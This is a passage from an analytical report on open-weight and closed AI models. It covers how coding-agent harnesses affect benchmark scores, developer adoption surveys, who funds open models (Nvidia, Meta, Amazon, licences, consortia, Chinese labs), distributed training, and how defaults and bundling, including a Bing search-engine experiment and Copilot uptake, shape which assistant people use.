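| GPT-5.5, Endor Labs' coding test | Codex: 61.5% | Cursor: 87.2% | Tunguz |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same test | Claude Code: 87.2% | Cursor: 91.1% | Tunguz |
| GPT-5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Codex: 49.6% | mini-SWE-agent: 33.9% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |

Only GPT-5, the oldest model in the table, did clearly better at home, and leaderboard entries may differ in more than the harness.

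Liu and Han's results are the most reliable because they also reran the same model in the same harness. On the hard repairs, these reruns reversed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also reversed 13%, while changing the model reversed 26%. No harness was best overall. Claude Code led by about 2 points with Opus 5.5 on easier repairs, but the lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

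The office-type tasks are a better test of Christensen's rule because agents still do them badly. Only about a quarter of attempts earned full credit. Even so, all three GPT-5.6 models scored about two points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so the difference may be chance, but the results show no sign of the advantage for Codex that the rule predicts. On a separate set of 26 tasks with images and other media, however, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra both did best in Codex.

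Changing the model usually affects performance more than changing the harness. In *Agents' Last Exam*, another benchmark that Liu and Han cite, twelve models in the same harness differed by 16.8 points, while five harnesses with the same model differed by 4.9. Mozilla calls the harness the layer that matters most and says that changing it can have the larger effect, which can happen with particular pairs.

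These experiments change the harness but keep the weights fixed, so they miss part of what integration may contribute. Training Claude inside Claude Code may have made it better at using tools in general, including in OpenCode. That would improve Anthropic's models without giving its harness an advantage.

Thompson does credit the harness itself. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 to little excitement, and Thompson says changes to Claude Code in December made it far more useful. But when Liu and Han ran the newer Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, it solved almost exactly as many of the hard repairs as it did in the current release. Perhaps the changes mattered for Opus 4.5 and stronger models no longer need them. If so, a good harness now matters less for this kind of work than it did with earlier models.

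The harness makes a larger difference to cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. A careless choice of harness could therefore cancel much of an open-weight model's price advantage. For example, a model that costs an eighth as much per token but needs three times as many tokens costs three-eighths as much per task.

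### What developers find difficult

Most companies don't choose models by benchmark scores alone. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a worldwide survey that the research company and Mozilla ran in May 2026 of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in production, meaning in software that people use, compared with 63% for closed models.

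The 12-point difference exaggerates closed models' lead because more developers use open models than closed ones. About 40% of all developers surveyed had an open model in production (51% of 79%), and about 45% had a closed one (63% of 71%).

Mozilla also lists the difficulties that developers have with open models:

| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Cost of infrastructure or computing | 27% |
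| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |

Developers who had given up on open models complained about cost and compliance roughly as often as those who still used them, but complained more about the work of running the models. These answers leave out anyone who never tried an open model, perhaps because its scores were too low, so they may understate how much performance matters.

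At companies with more than 1,000 employees, 73% of professional developers using closed models had them in production, compared with 54% at small companies. For open models, the figure was 53% to 57% across company sizes. SlashData concludes that a lack of money or expertise can't be the main obstacle, since large companies have more of both. It blames immature tools and hosting.

Other explanations are possible. Closed labs sell security certificates and privacy terms with their models, which large companies often require. Open models are also free to download, so developers may try many they never meant to put into production. Still, the complaints are mostly about servers, updates and support, which suggests that closed labs gain more from selling a complete service than from fitting a model closely to its harness.

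### The case for separate suppliers

A customer can buy such a service without buying a closed model. Specialist hosts such as Fireworks choose the chips, install the serving software and replace faulty machines, which removes many of the difficulties in Mozilla's list. The rapid growth of open-weight models on Databricks' gateway suggests that large companies are willing to pay for this. Unlike a closed lab, a host can't retrain the base model whenever it finds a problem, but most of the complaints in the survey don't require retraining to fix.

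Open harnesses also work well with both kinds of model. Across the ten models in *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode averaged 66.3 points, Claude Code 65.5 and Codex 65.3. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested three models in several harnesses and found that OpenCode worked about equally well with all three. Improving an open harness can therefore benefit users of many models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three open harnesses with two models and found that each harness tended to fail in its own way with both. OpenCode, for example, often idled until time ran out, and fixing that fault would help with either model.

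Open-weight developers can also integrate their own products. Z.ai sells a harness called ZCode and advertises that its GLM-5.3 model scores 2.4 points higher in ZCode than in Claude Code. That gain is within ordinary variation, since ten identical runs of one agent can differ by 2 to 6 points. Lambert points out that an open-weight developer that favours its own product faces a conflict, because people download the weights to use them elsewhere. The 29-point loss in the fine-tuning experiment shows how much training for only one harness could hurt performance.

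Christensen's talk contains another argument for open weights. If one part of a system has to be as good as possible, the parts around it have to adapt to it. Google could adapt Linux to its search engine because Linux is open source, whereas companies writing for Windows had to fit their software to Windows. Similarly, a firm can change an open-weight model to suit its product, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. A closed lab's customers can't fully integrate the model and product in this way.

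The small open-weight models that Lambert recommends for repeated tasks could also work inside closed products. A closed agent such as Claude Code would call each one as a tool for the one to three tasks it does extremely well. Developers would judge these models by the time and computing power they save, not by their scores on general tests. Lambert says closed models are still better at most of these tasks, so the savings would have to outweigh some loss of quality.

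### Which tasks favour each side

The case for separate suppliers is strongest where the task is clear and somebody can check the result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 642 programming tasks after engineers had corrected faulty instructions and grading. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4%, Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent 97.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex 96.9%. On the 51 hardest tasks, Opus solved 50, Astra 46 and Kimi 45. Some of the researchers work for Reflection, which makes open-weight models, but they have released the tasks and the grading method for others to check.

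They also ran three open-weight models in three open harnesses. The gap between the best and worst harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for the weaker Inkling. In *Harness-Bench*, weaker models also depended more on the harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open harness.

A good harness therefore matters most to people who run small models on their own machines, particularly machines with little memory. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context, less than a tenth of what many current models can read. A modified harness shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With it, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. The same modification helped three other models without adjustment, so this gain did not depend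 on the model and harness having the same owner.

For work with images and mixed documents, a product that its maker has already tested is a safer choice. On the 26 tasks of this kind in *Harness-Bench*, Kimi K3 scored 72.7 in the open harness OpenClaw but only 28.1 in Codex. A firm that combines a model and a harness itself can get the higher score, but it has to do its own testing to catch failures like the one in Codex.

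Closed models have a clearer lead in scientific work. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in Claude Code on tasks from real research. Kimi trailed by 6 points in biology, 16 in chemistry and materials science, and 10 in physics. The comparison can't show whether Opus has better weights or just suits Anthropic's harness better, but a laboratory choosing between the two products would have reason to prefer Opus either way.

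Benchmarks are least informative about an assistant that somebody works with all day. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on their tests but was less pleasant to use, and they thought Anthropic's better harness was part of the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic each owned both their model and their harness, so ownership alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic had put more effort into the product, and Cursor's high scores with other companies' models suggest that a firm can build a good product around a model it doesn't own.

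## Who coordinates and pays for open-weight models

A firm that builds on a model it doesn't own still needs someone to train the next one. Cursor could start from Kimi K2.5 only because Moonshot had already paid to train it. Supporters of open models often cite Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers, as proof that many companies can together maintain something none of them owns.

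### Why nobody can patch a set of weights

Suppose an engineer at a chip company finds that Linux handles one of the company's network cards badly. She changes twenty lines of code and sends them to the person who maintains that part of Linux. The maintainer checks the change and passes it up to Linus Torvalds, who started the project and still has the final say. A new version comes out every nine or ten weeks with thousands of such changes. Improvements accumulate because nobody has to rewrite the rest of the code.

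An engineer can send in a patch for a network driver, and a reviewer can see what it does to that driver, but nobody can improve Moonshot's model by sending in a few corrected weights. Each weight affects many unrelated answers, so a change that improves contract summaries may make the model worse at programming, and only testing would reveal it. Developers also have to redo their fine-tuning when they move to a new base model, and somebody has to pay in advance for the single long, expensive training run that each new base needs.

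Companies also have a selfish reason to contribute to Linux. Once Linux includes the engineer's fix, the network card works with every later version, whereas the company would have to reapply a private fix each time. A company that pays a fiftieth of the cost of a training run gets no benefit as specific as that.

In Interconnects, Lambert says Linux became self-sustaining once it was big enough to be the best tool for many jobs. He sees only a narrow path for open models to do the same, because building the best ones takes so much capital. But weights stay useful for a fairly long time, and many companies still use workflows built on Llama 3, released in 2024.

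### What outsiders can improve together

The Linux comparison works better for the materials used to train a model. Suppose a researcher finds that the program that prepared Olmo's mathematical texts dropped some minus signs. She can fix the program, and Ai2 can use the corrected texts in its next training run. Her fix survives even though Ai2 replaces all the weights. Other companies can also adapt the same recipe to train their own models.

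Nvidia publishes the training code for its Nemotron models and all the data it legally can. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, points out that this is not all the data it used, so outsiders can reuse most of the training recipe but can't reproduce it exactly.

Tests are also easy to share. The computer scientist Ben Recht credits much of AI's progress to researchers working on the same datasets, competing on the same benchmarks and publishing their code. In *The World Is Something We Make* (2026), he traces this practice to work on recognising handwritten digits at Bell Labs in the 1960s, and thinks it could produce a truly open language model.

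A researcher could test an idea for recognising digits by training a whole new system. But to learn whether corrected minus signs help a frontier model, somebody has to pay for a frontier run, or test the change on a small model and hope the result carries over. Somebody also has to choose among the contributions. More than 500 people work on Nemotron. Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro told Interconnects that they are organised by "invitation, not control", but they all work for one company, which pays for the chips.

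### Training across many sites

Another idea is to pool chips instead of money. In ordinary training, each of thousands of chips calculates from its share of the text how the weights should change. The chips sit close together because they have to average their results after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes per number, each chip or group of chips has to exchange about 144 gigabytes per step. That would take 19 minutes over an internet connection of one gigabit per second, while the calculation might take 20 seconds.

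*DiLoCo* (2023), from Google DeepMind, describes a training method in which sites communicate far less often. Each site trains its own full copy of the model alone for several hundred steps, then sends only the total change in its weights. The method averages these changes, as in federated learning, and combines the result with the direction of earlier rounds to produce the next shared version. In tests with small language models on eight groups of chips, this worked as well as ordinary training while using 500 times less communication. In the example above, 500 steps would take 2.8 hours, so a 19-minute transfer would add about 12% to the training time.

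Prime Intellect used a version of this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. Covenant-72B, from early 2026, was one of the largest public runs over the internet. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for pretraining at six operations per active weight per token, which allows a rough comparison with Moonshot's Kimi K2 from July 2025:

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Operations |
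|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, many sites | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, many sites | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Kimi K2, conventional training | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2 took about six times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on K2, so K2.5 took more still. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, is eleven times the figure for K2.5. GPT-5 therefore took at least 70 times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

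Besides coping with slow connections, every site needs enough memory for the whole model, or a fast local network to split it across machines. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes, and training needs several times that. The contributors would therefore have to be data centres, which would still have to pay for the chips and electricity.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks. Many sites can run the current model and send back the text of their attempts, while one central site adjusts the weights. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-weight INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025. The sites still need new weights regularly so that their attempts come from an up-to-date model, but they don't have to exchange results at every training step. As developers put more of their computing power into reinforcement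 learning, chips scattered across many sites become more useful to them.

### Nvidia sells more chips

Until somebody finds a cheaper way to build them, near-frontier open models depend on companies that have their own reasons to give them away. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, has promised the most money. Lambert cites a reported $26 billion, which the news site gentic.news says Nvidia will spend over about five years, or roughly $5.2 billion a year. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*.

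Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, explained the motive in July while defending Chinese open models: "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). If Nvidia keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, its open models pay for themselves if they bring in about $8.7 billion of extra sales a year. They could also protect existing sales. If a few closed labs end up with most of the market, they can afford to design their own chips, while a thousand smaller firms will keep buying Nvidia's.

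Nvidia's engineers also learn from training Nemotron what future chips will have to do. According to Turing Post, Catanzaro puts this first among Nemotron's purposes and thinks Nvidia's survival depends on it. But Nvidia could learn this from models it never published. It also benefits from Kimi without paying for it, since any good open model helps sell chips.

In April 2026, Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* listed three reasons Nvidia might stop supporting open models. Its Nemotron models could become good enough to annoy the closed labs that are its biggest customers. Competitors could cut into its chip profits. Or its models could do so well that it decides to keep the best one for itself.

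A change of leadership, which Lambert had not listed, came first. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned with immediate effect. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor, and the company said it expected no interruption to its product plans. Two days later, in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) predicted that the money for open models "will very likely dry up". He argued that open models had been a founder's bet, and that Nvidia's first priority would now be to keep deliveries going for the next two years. He also thought open models had lost a powerful defender in Washington, where the White House had considered putting conditions on American companies that use Chinese models.

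On 1 December Nvidia announced more open models. The first Nemotron 4 model, Super, is due in early 2027, with a larger and a cheaper version to follow (杨, 2026, *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*). Nvidia therefore did not cancel the programme as soon as Huang left. But the announcement is weak evidence about the next budget, because Nvidia must have started work on these models well before he left.

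Lambert thinks Nvidia's approach has to start earning its money back within a few years, or another company has to find a way to profit from openness on the scale of the closed labs' API sales. He thinks it more likely that neither will happen. Open models would then shift towards efficiency and specialised tasks, such as repetitive work with private data on a company's own servers. Nvidia already emphasises speed in Super, claiming up to five times as many tokens from the same hardware.

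### Meta makes its rivals' product cheaper

Cheap AI hurts companies that depend on selling tokens but costs Meta little, because Meta earns its money from advertising. In October 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either model.

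He argues that open models can limit what closed labs charge even if they win few customers. A buyer who can get an open model for a dollar has good reason to refuse a closed one at ten, unless the closed one does much better work. On Amazon's private programming tasks, Muse Spark Open scored 28.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, so the open model gives buyers little leverage on work of that difficulty.

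Anthropic's revenue grew by about 147% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. Muse Spark Open could not have caused this slowdown, because Meta released the weights after the third quarter had ended. Other open models may have contributed, though growth of 147% in a quarter would have been hard to repeat in any case.

Meta backed away from open models when it shifted its focus from Llama, and it could do so again if it tries to earn money from its closed models. Patience predicts that Muse Spark Open will be good enough for many of the customers that Muse Wonder needs. To win those customers, Meta could release its next open model later or make it weaker, so that it gives away only what it no longer expects to sell.

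### Amazon sells cloud services

Amazon has a more direct way to make money from an open model. Customers can download Ergo or rent it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Other hosts can offer the same weights, but not on Amazon's Trainium chips. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Bedrock, and 2,200 in a limited preview on Trainium.

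Ergo also gives companies an alternative to Chinese models. In *Podcast #21*, a conversation with Brand, Lambert (2026) recalls Amazon's chief executive telling investors that customers want a good open model and worry about long-term dependence on China. Ergo scored 65.4 on Amazon's private programming tasks, compared with 58.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Kimi scored higher on most of the public tests that Amazon published.

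Amazon would have less reason to pay for a successor if its customers were happy to rent other companies' models. It is already preparing for that, and its senior vice-president Peter DeSantis has promised to optimise partners' models for the new chips too. The company has also changed course abruptly before. It closed its AGI lab in July 2026, and Brand says everyone assumed it had abandoned its own model family, but Ergo came out just over four months later.

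### Licences that claim a share of revenue

A company that trains an open model but runs no large cloud needs another way to get paid by whoever hosts the model. The licence for Kimi K2.5 required little more than attribution from large products. Ergo's licence requires certain commercial users to share revenue with the developer, an arrangement Brand calls "now more and more common".

If a host spends 80 cents to process a million tokens and owes the developer 20% of its revenue, it has to charge at least $1.00 to break even, because it keeps only 80 cents of each dollar. The licence fee therefore raises the host's break-even price by a quarter. That reduces one of the main attractions of open weights, their low price, but it gives the developer income from customers it doesn't serve directly.

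Licence fees could become substantial. Fireworks alone processes 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers have adapted. At 23 cents per million tokens, the average for open-weight models on OpenRouter in 2025, that would bring in $9.2 million a day, or about $3.4 billion a year. A 20% share would give the developers whose models Fireworks runs roughly $670 million a year to divide among them. Lambert puts the cost of training a relevant model at billions of dollars, so it would take fees from several hosts of that size to pay for one.

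Collecting the fees may be hard. A developer can find the big hosts and check their price lists, but it can't see how much a bank uses the weights on its own servers. Hosts can also switch to a model with a free licence if one is nearly as good, so the fees will be hard to sustain as long as Nvidia, Meta or a Chinese lab is willing to give such a model away. Lambert calls it crucial to find out from the labs whether revenue sharing works, but neither he nor Brand knew of an answer.

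### Chinese labs need reach, and chips

The strongest open-weight models have mostly come from companies with less money than Nvidia, Meta or Amazon. Moonshot and Z.ai publish weights partly to become known outside China. A bank in Frankfurt that won't send documents to a server in Beijing can download Moonshot's Kimi and run it itself, and developers who try the free weights may later buy a subscription. Lambert writes in Interconnects AI that high benchmark scores also help the labs raise money, because investors want to see them keeping up with the frontier.

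This works only while publicity is worth more than the sales lost to free weights. Once Kimi is well known, Moonshot will have less to gain from publishing the next version and more to lose. It already sold Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights, and it could lengthen that delay and still release the weights.

A shortage of chips could slow these labs sooner. Chinese companies could previously rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips overseas, according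 to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Early signs suggest that the tighter controls are having an effect. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the price of renting chips in Asia fell after the US closed routes for smuggling them to China. Chinese customers having to leave and freeing up chips for others could explain the drop, but the drop alone doesn't establish who left.

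A delay at Moonshot would lengthen the capability lag until another developer overtook Kimi. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier at its release, so American labs could limit the increase in the lag but would not immediately reverse it. Moonshot could also serve more of its customers on Huawei's chips and save its remaining Nvidia chips for training.

Chips are scarce outside China too. Lambert reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much capacity that hosts of open models struggle to get enough. When every host is full, none has to cut prices to attract customers, so buyers get less of the saving that open weights should bring. Lambert expects closed labs to win under these conditions because they can spread their costs over more customers and fit their models to their own data centres. More chips would help open models by making training cheaper and increasing competition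 among hosts.

### Public money

Governments and charities can pay for models that no company has a reason to release. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. Current AI, a non-profit backed by France, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce, has $400 million in commitments to build a free public alternative to the big companies' AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*).

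At Nvidia's planned rate of spending, $400 million would last four weeks. That is plenty for good datasets, tests and smaller models, especially in languages with few paying customers, but not enough for a series of frontier models. A public project also needs money after training to run servers for people without suitable hardware. Those costs grow as more people use the model, and the next government may not want to pay them.

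Political support is growing in the US as well. In September, the Open Source Initiative, which defines open-source AI, joined others in calling for the country to develop more open models (*We Must Open the Frontier*, 2026). Lambert expects more governments to become interested as they realise that only a few companies control the strongest models. He also points out that training a model near the frontier costs far less than running it for large numbers of people, so even a medium-sized country could afford to train one if others paid for most of its use.

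### A consortium to share the cost

Each of these sponsors can leave whenever its interests change. Lambert concludes that a consortium, in which many companies jointly pay for shared models, is the only stable long-term source of well-funded open models near the frontier. The idea developed in a conversation with Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads Marin, another project that publishes everything about its models. Lambert thinks many companies would pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough others joined. In return, members could influence decisions such as model size or get the models early.

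The main obstacle is that a company can wait for the others to pay and then download the result. Suppose a model costs $1 billion, and each of 50 companies would gain $60 million from having it. Together they would gain $3 billion, and each would have to pay only $20 million. But a company that refuses saves its $20 million and still gets the model if the others go ahead. It has a financial reason to join only if

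*b* + *qv* > *C* / *n*,

where *C* is the cost of the model, *n* is the number of members and *v* is what the model is worth to the company. *q* is the probability that the project would fail without this company's money, and *b* is the value of benefits that only members get. If *q* is 10%, the first 50 companies count *qv* as $6 million each, so membership has to bring them another $14 million in private benefits.

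Early access could be worth that much, but only if non-members must wait long enough for the delay to matter. A consortium can therefore make its funding more secure by lengthening that wait, but the model is then less open. It could also collect no money until all 50 companies have signed. If there are exactly 50 possible members, each one's signature then decides whether the model exists, *q* rises to 1, and paying $20 million for a gain of $60 million is an easy choice. With 500 possible members, each can again leave others to sign.

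Members would also disagree about what to build. A bank may want a small model that fits on its own servers, while a software company wants the strongest coding agent possible. Lambert's first instinct is to expect a consortium to fail, because training a good model takes intense focus on one goal and a consortium has to satisfy all its members. He thinks companies will eventually need open models badly enough to try anyway.

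Talent may be harder to secure than money. When Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, was asked why nobody had spent a few billion dollars on an open American model better than Kimi, he blamed a shortage of talent. He said most of the best people work at four closed labs and the rest are split among a hundred start-ups. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have spent more than the leading Chinese labs and still fallen behind them at times. A new consortium would probably do better to hire an existing lab than to start its own.

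The closest thing so far to a coordinator for open-weight models is the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia announced in March 2026. Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* describes a first project in which Nvidia and the French lab Mistral would train a base model together, while other members contributed data, tests and expertise in their fields. Members now include the software companies Databricks and Perplexity and the security firm CrowdStrike, and two more security firms joined for Nemotron 4.

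The coalition partly gets around the free-rider problem. A security firm that contributes tests for spotting malicious code gets a model that is better at the firm's own work, much as the chip company gets a network card that works with Linux. But although members share some of the work, Nvidia still pays the largest share of the bill, and Lambert describes the coalition as Nvidia's attempt to bankroll the idea by itself.

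### Whether Chinese labs are running out of money

In his April article, Lambert also predicted that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai would show signs of financial trouble "in the coming years" if they kept giving away their best models, and that their models would fall further behind. By midyear, he thought the trouble could start before the end of 2026 and show up in the models three to nine months later.

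Open-weight models had not fallen further behind by early December. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Investors had also been willing to pay. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, three months before Lambert's article.

The evidence from prices is more mixed. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, when DeepSeek V4 cost 87 cents, and DeepSeek raised its prices sharply in August. Labs might charge more because they need money, or because they have better models and too few chips to meet demand.

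So far, more companies have been releasing models near the frontier, although Lambert expected fewer and fewer to do so. Meta returned to open weights in October, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small in November, and Amazon followed with Ergo. Lambert also hoped that the American start-up Reflection would challenge the Chinese labs, but it has not done so yet. Its model Beam came last among the seven open-weight models in Amazon's private tests, although Amazon is a competitor and chose the tasks.

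The new chip rule will make the forecast harder to judge, because a delay to Moonshot's next model could come from a lack of chips, money or both. A lab short of money would probably cut staff, raise prices or stop publishing its best weights, whereas a lab short only of chips might keep hiring and publishing but release models less often.

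## How defaults and bundles decide which model is used

An open-weight developer can fund a good model and still have few users if people use whichever assistant comes with their phone or office software. Defaults have clearly helped Google in web search, mostly by keeping people from trying alternatives. The evidence on AI assistants is more mixed. Microsoft has put Copilot in front of 450 million commercial subscribers, but only about one in fifteen has a paid licence. Defaults seem to matter more in the choice of the model behind the assistant. The company that makes the phone, browser or office suite chooses that model, and nearly all its users leave the choice to the company.

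### Defaults, bundles and ties

A *default* is the option a user gets without choosing, such as Google search in Chrome's address bar. *Bundling* means supplying products together, as when Microsoft includes a basic version of Copilot with its office software. *Tying* is stricter, because the seller won't supply one product unless the customer also takes another. For example, a phone maker faces a tie if it must install an app store owner's assistant to license the store.

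Bundling can lead a firm to choose an assistant it values less. Suppose a firm's office software supplier sells an assistant for $12 per employee per month that the firm values at $20, and a rival sells one for $8 that the firm values at $25. The firm would gain $8 from the supplier's assistant and $17 from the rival's, so it buys the rival's. If the supplier instead includes its assistant in the price of the office suite, the firm can no longer save $12 by refusing it. The firm then keeps the supplier's assistant, because using it is worth the full $20, compared with a gain of $17 from the rival's.

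In general, with *v* for value and *p* for price, the rival wins against a separate product if

*v*(rival) − *p*(rival) > *v*(supplier) − *p*(supplier),

and against a bundled one only if

*v*(rival) − *p*(rival) > *v*(supplier).

The main attraction of open-weight models is often their low price. But even when the weights are free, somebody has to pay for the servers, so these models can't undercut a bundled assistant that costs the customer nothing extra. This assumes that the firm wants only one assistant, and many firms use several.

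Defaults work differently, because the user could change them at no charge. Some people keep the default because switching takes effort, such as finding the right setting. Some never think about the choice. Others consider it but underrate the alternative because they have never tried it. A screen that makes everyone choose would deal with the inattention, but people who have never tried the rival would probably pick the product they know.

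### An experiment with search engines

Allcott and colleagues, whose estimate from Bing's logs found only a small gain from more data, also ran a field experiment to separate these reasons. In their model, the share of people who use something other than the default search engine is

share = (1 − φ) × S(Δ − σ(1 − δ)).

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention to the choice. Δ is how much better people believe the alternative is than the default, and is negative if they believe it is worse. σ is the one-off switching cost, and multiplying it by 1 − δ spreads it over all the later periods in which the person benefits. Because tastes differ, S converts the result into the fraction of attentive people who prefer the alternative. If a third of people never pay attention and 15% of the rest would choose Bing, Bing gets 10% of Chrome users.

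In spring 2024 the researchers recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer. A total of 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the main results cover the 1,461 who met all the conditions and kept it for two months. Before the experiment, 96% of participants used Google for most of their searches. The researchers assigned these Google users at random to different treatments:

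| Treatment | Took the offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose a default search engine | no payment | 1.2% chose Bing |
| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose | 58% | 33% of those who accepted kept Bing |
| $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no later reminder | 81% | 46% of those who accepted still used Bing after two months |

The 1.2% suggests that a troublesome settings menu held back few Google users. The researchers showed them how to change the setting, and hardly anyone wanted to. Bing users were less content, and 14% of them switched to Google when they had to choose.

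Two weeks of using Bing changed many people's minds. Those who kept it had faced the same choice as the first group, but now knew what Bing was like. In the exit survey, 66% of them said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. People who accept $10 to use Bing probably mind it less than those who refuse, so the 33% would not apply to everyone. But about 19% of everyone who received the offer kept Bing, compared with 1.2% of those who chose without trying it.

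The changed default kept some people in the third group because they had come to like Bing, and others through inattention or the effort of switching. Nobody asked this group to choose again after their two days, and they switched back to Google slowly. Two-thirds were still using Bing after a week and 60% after two weeks. Among those still using it at the end, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

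Allcott and colleagues estimate from all the treatments together that switching costs were negligible but that 34% of users were permanently inattentive. They also found that many people hardly cared which search engine they used, since a $1 payment to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%. Others cared a great deal, and even $25 raised Bing's share only to 74%.

The participants were paid survey-takers with more education than the average American, and they may respond more readily to small payments. The researchers also left out phones, where they think switching costs could be higher. This is a serious gap when applying the results to assistants, because phones are one of the main places they come preinstalled.

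### What carries over to AI assistants

The finding about experience probably applies even more strongly to open-weight models. Most Google users had at least heard of Bing. An office worker who has never heard of Moonshot's Kimi can't tell from its name in a menu whether it would summarise a contract properly, and would have good reason to pick ChatGPT or Copilot. Letting people choose their model would do little for Moonshot until they had some experience of Kimi.

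Switching assistants is likely to be harder than switching search engines, because an assistant learns about its user and may be connected to a firm's files. A default could therefore bring in users before they have strong opinions and keep them later because switching has become difficult.

However, people can use several assistants at once. A browser sends searches from its address bar to one search engine, but somebody with Copilot in Word can keep Claude open in another window and use whichever does better on a task. The default then gets the easy jobs but not necessarily the important ones. People may also notice quality more in assistants than in search, because a spreadsheet with wrong totals is harder to put up with than badly ordered search results. When Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, its share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, too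 small a drop to distinguish from chance.

Defaults already have a weaker hold on programmers, who compare products as part of their work. Most of them keep their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and GitHub's coding assistant had 4.7 million paid subscribers by July 2026. Yet Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11* (2026) reports that the assistant was losing developers' interest to Cursor and Claude Code, which had both grown faster over the previous year. Vercel's customers also moved much of their traffic to new models within weeks.

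In companies, the IT department often chooses the assistant that employees use. It reads the contract, tests the product and decides what staff may install. A third of search users forgot that they had a choice, but an IT department is unlikely to. Still, it has reasons to prefer an existing supplier, which has already passed its security checks, and its decision sets the default for thousands of employees.

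### Copilot in Windows and Office

Microsoft's Copilot is the best test of bundling so far, because it is in the Windows 11 taskbar and in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and some keyboards have a key for it. In July 2026 Windows Latest reported that fewer than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's commercial customers paid for it.

That figure measures only paid uptake. Business customers with an eligible Microsoft 365 plan automatically get Copilot Chat at no extra charge, which can search the web and read files the user uploads. The paid licence, which costs large companies an extra $30 per user per month, can also read the user's emails, meetings, chats and files, and comes with more capable agents. So only the free version is bundled, and companies have to choose to buy the paid one. Windows Latest says people use the free version a lot. The low paid share shows that a default does not automatically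 persuade companies to pay $30 more, but it is weak evidence about whether people use the default.

The figure was also nearly out of date when it appeared:

| Microsoft's results | Paid seats | Share of 450 million subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| Spring 2026 | 20 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | over 30 million | about 6.7% |

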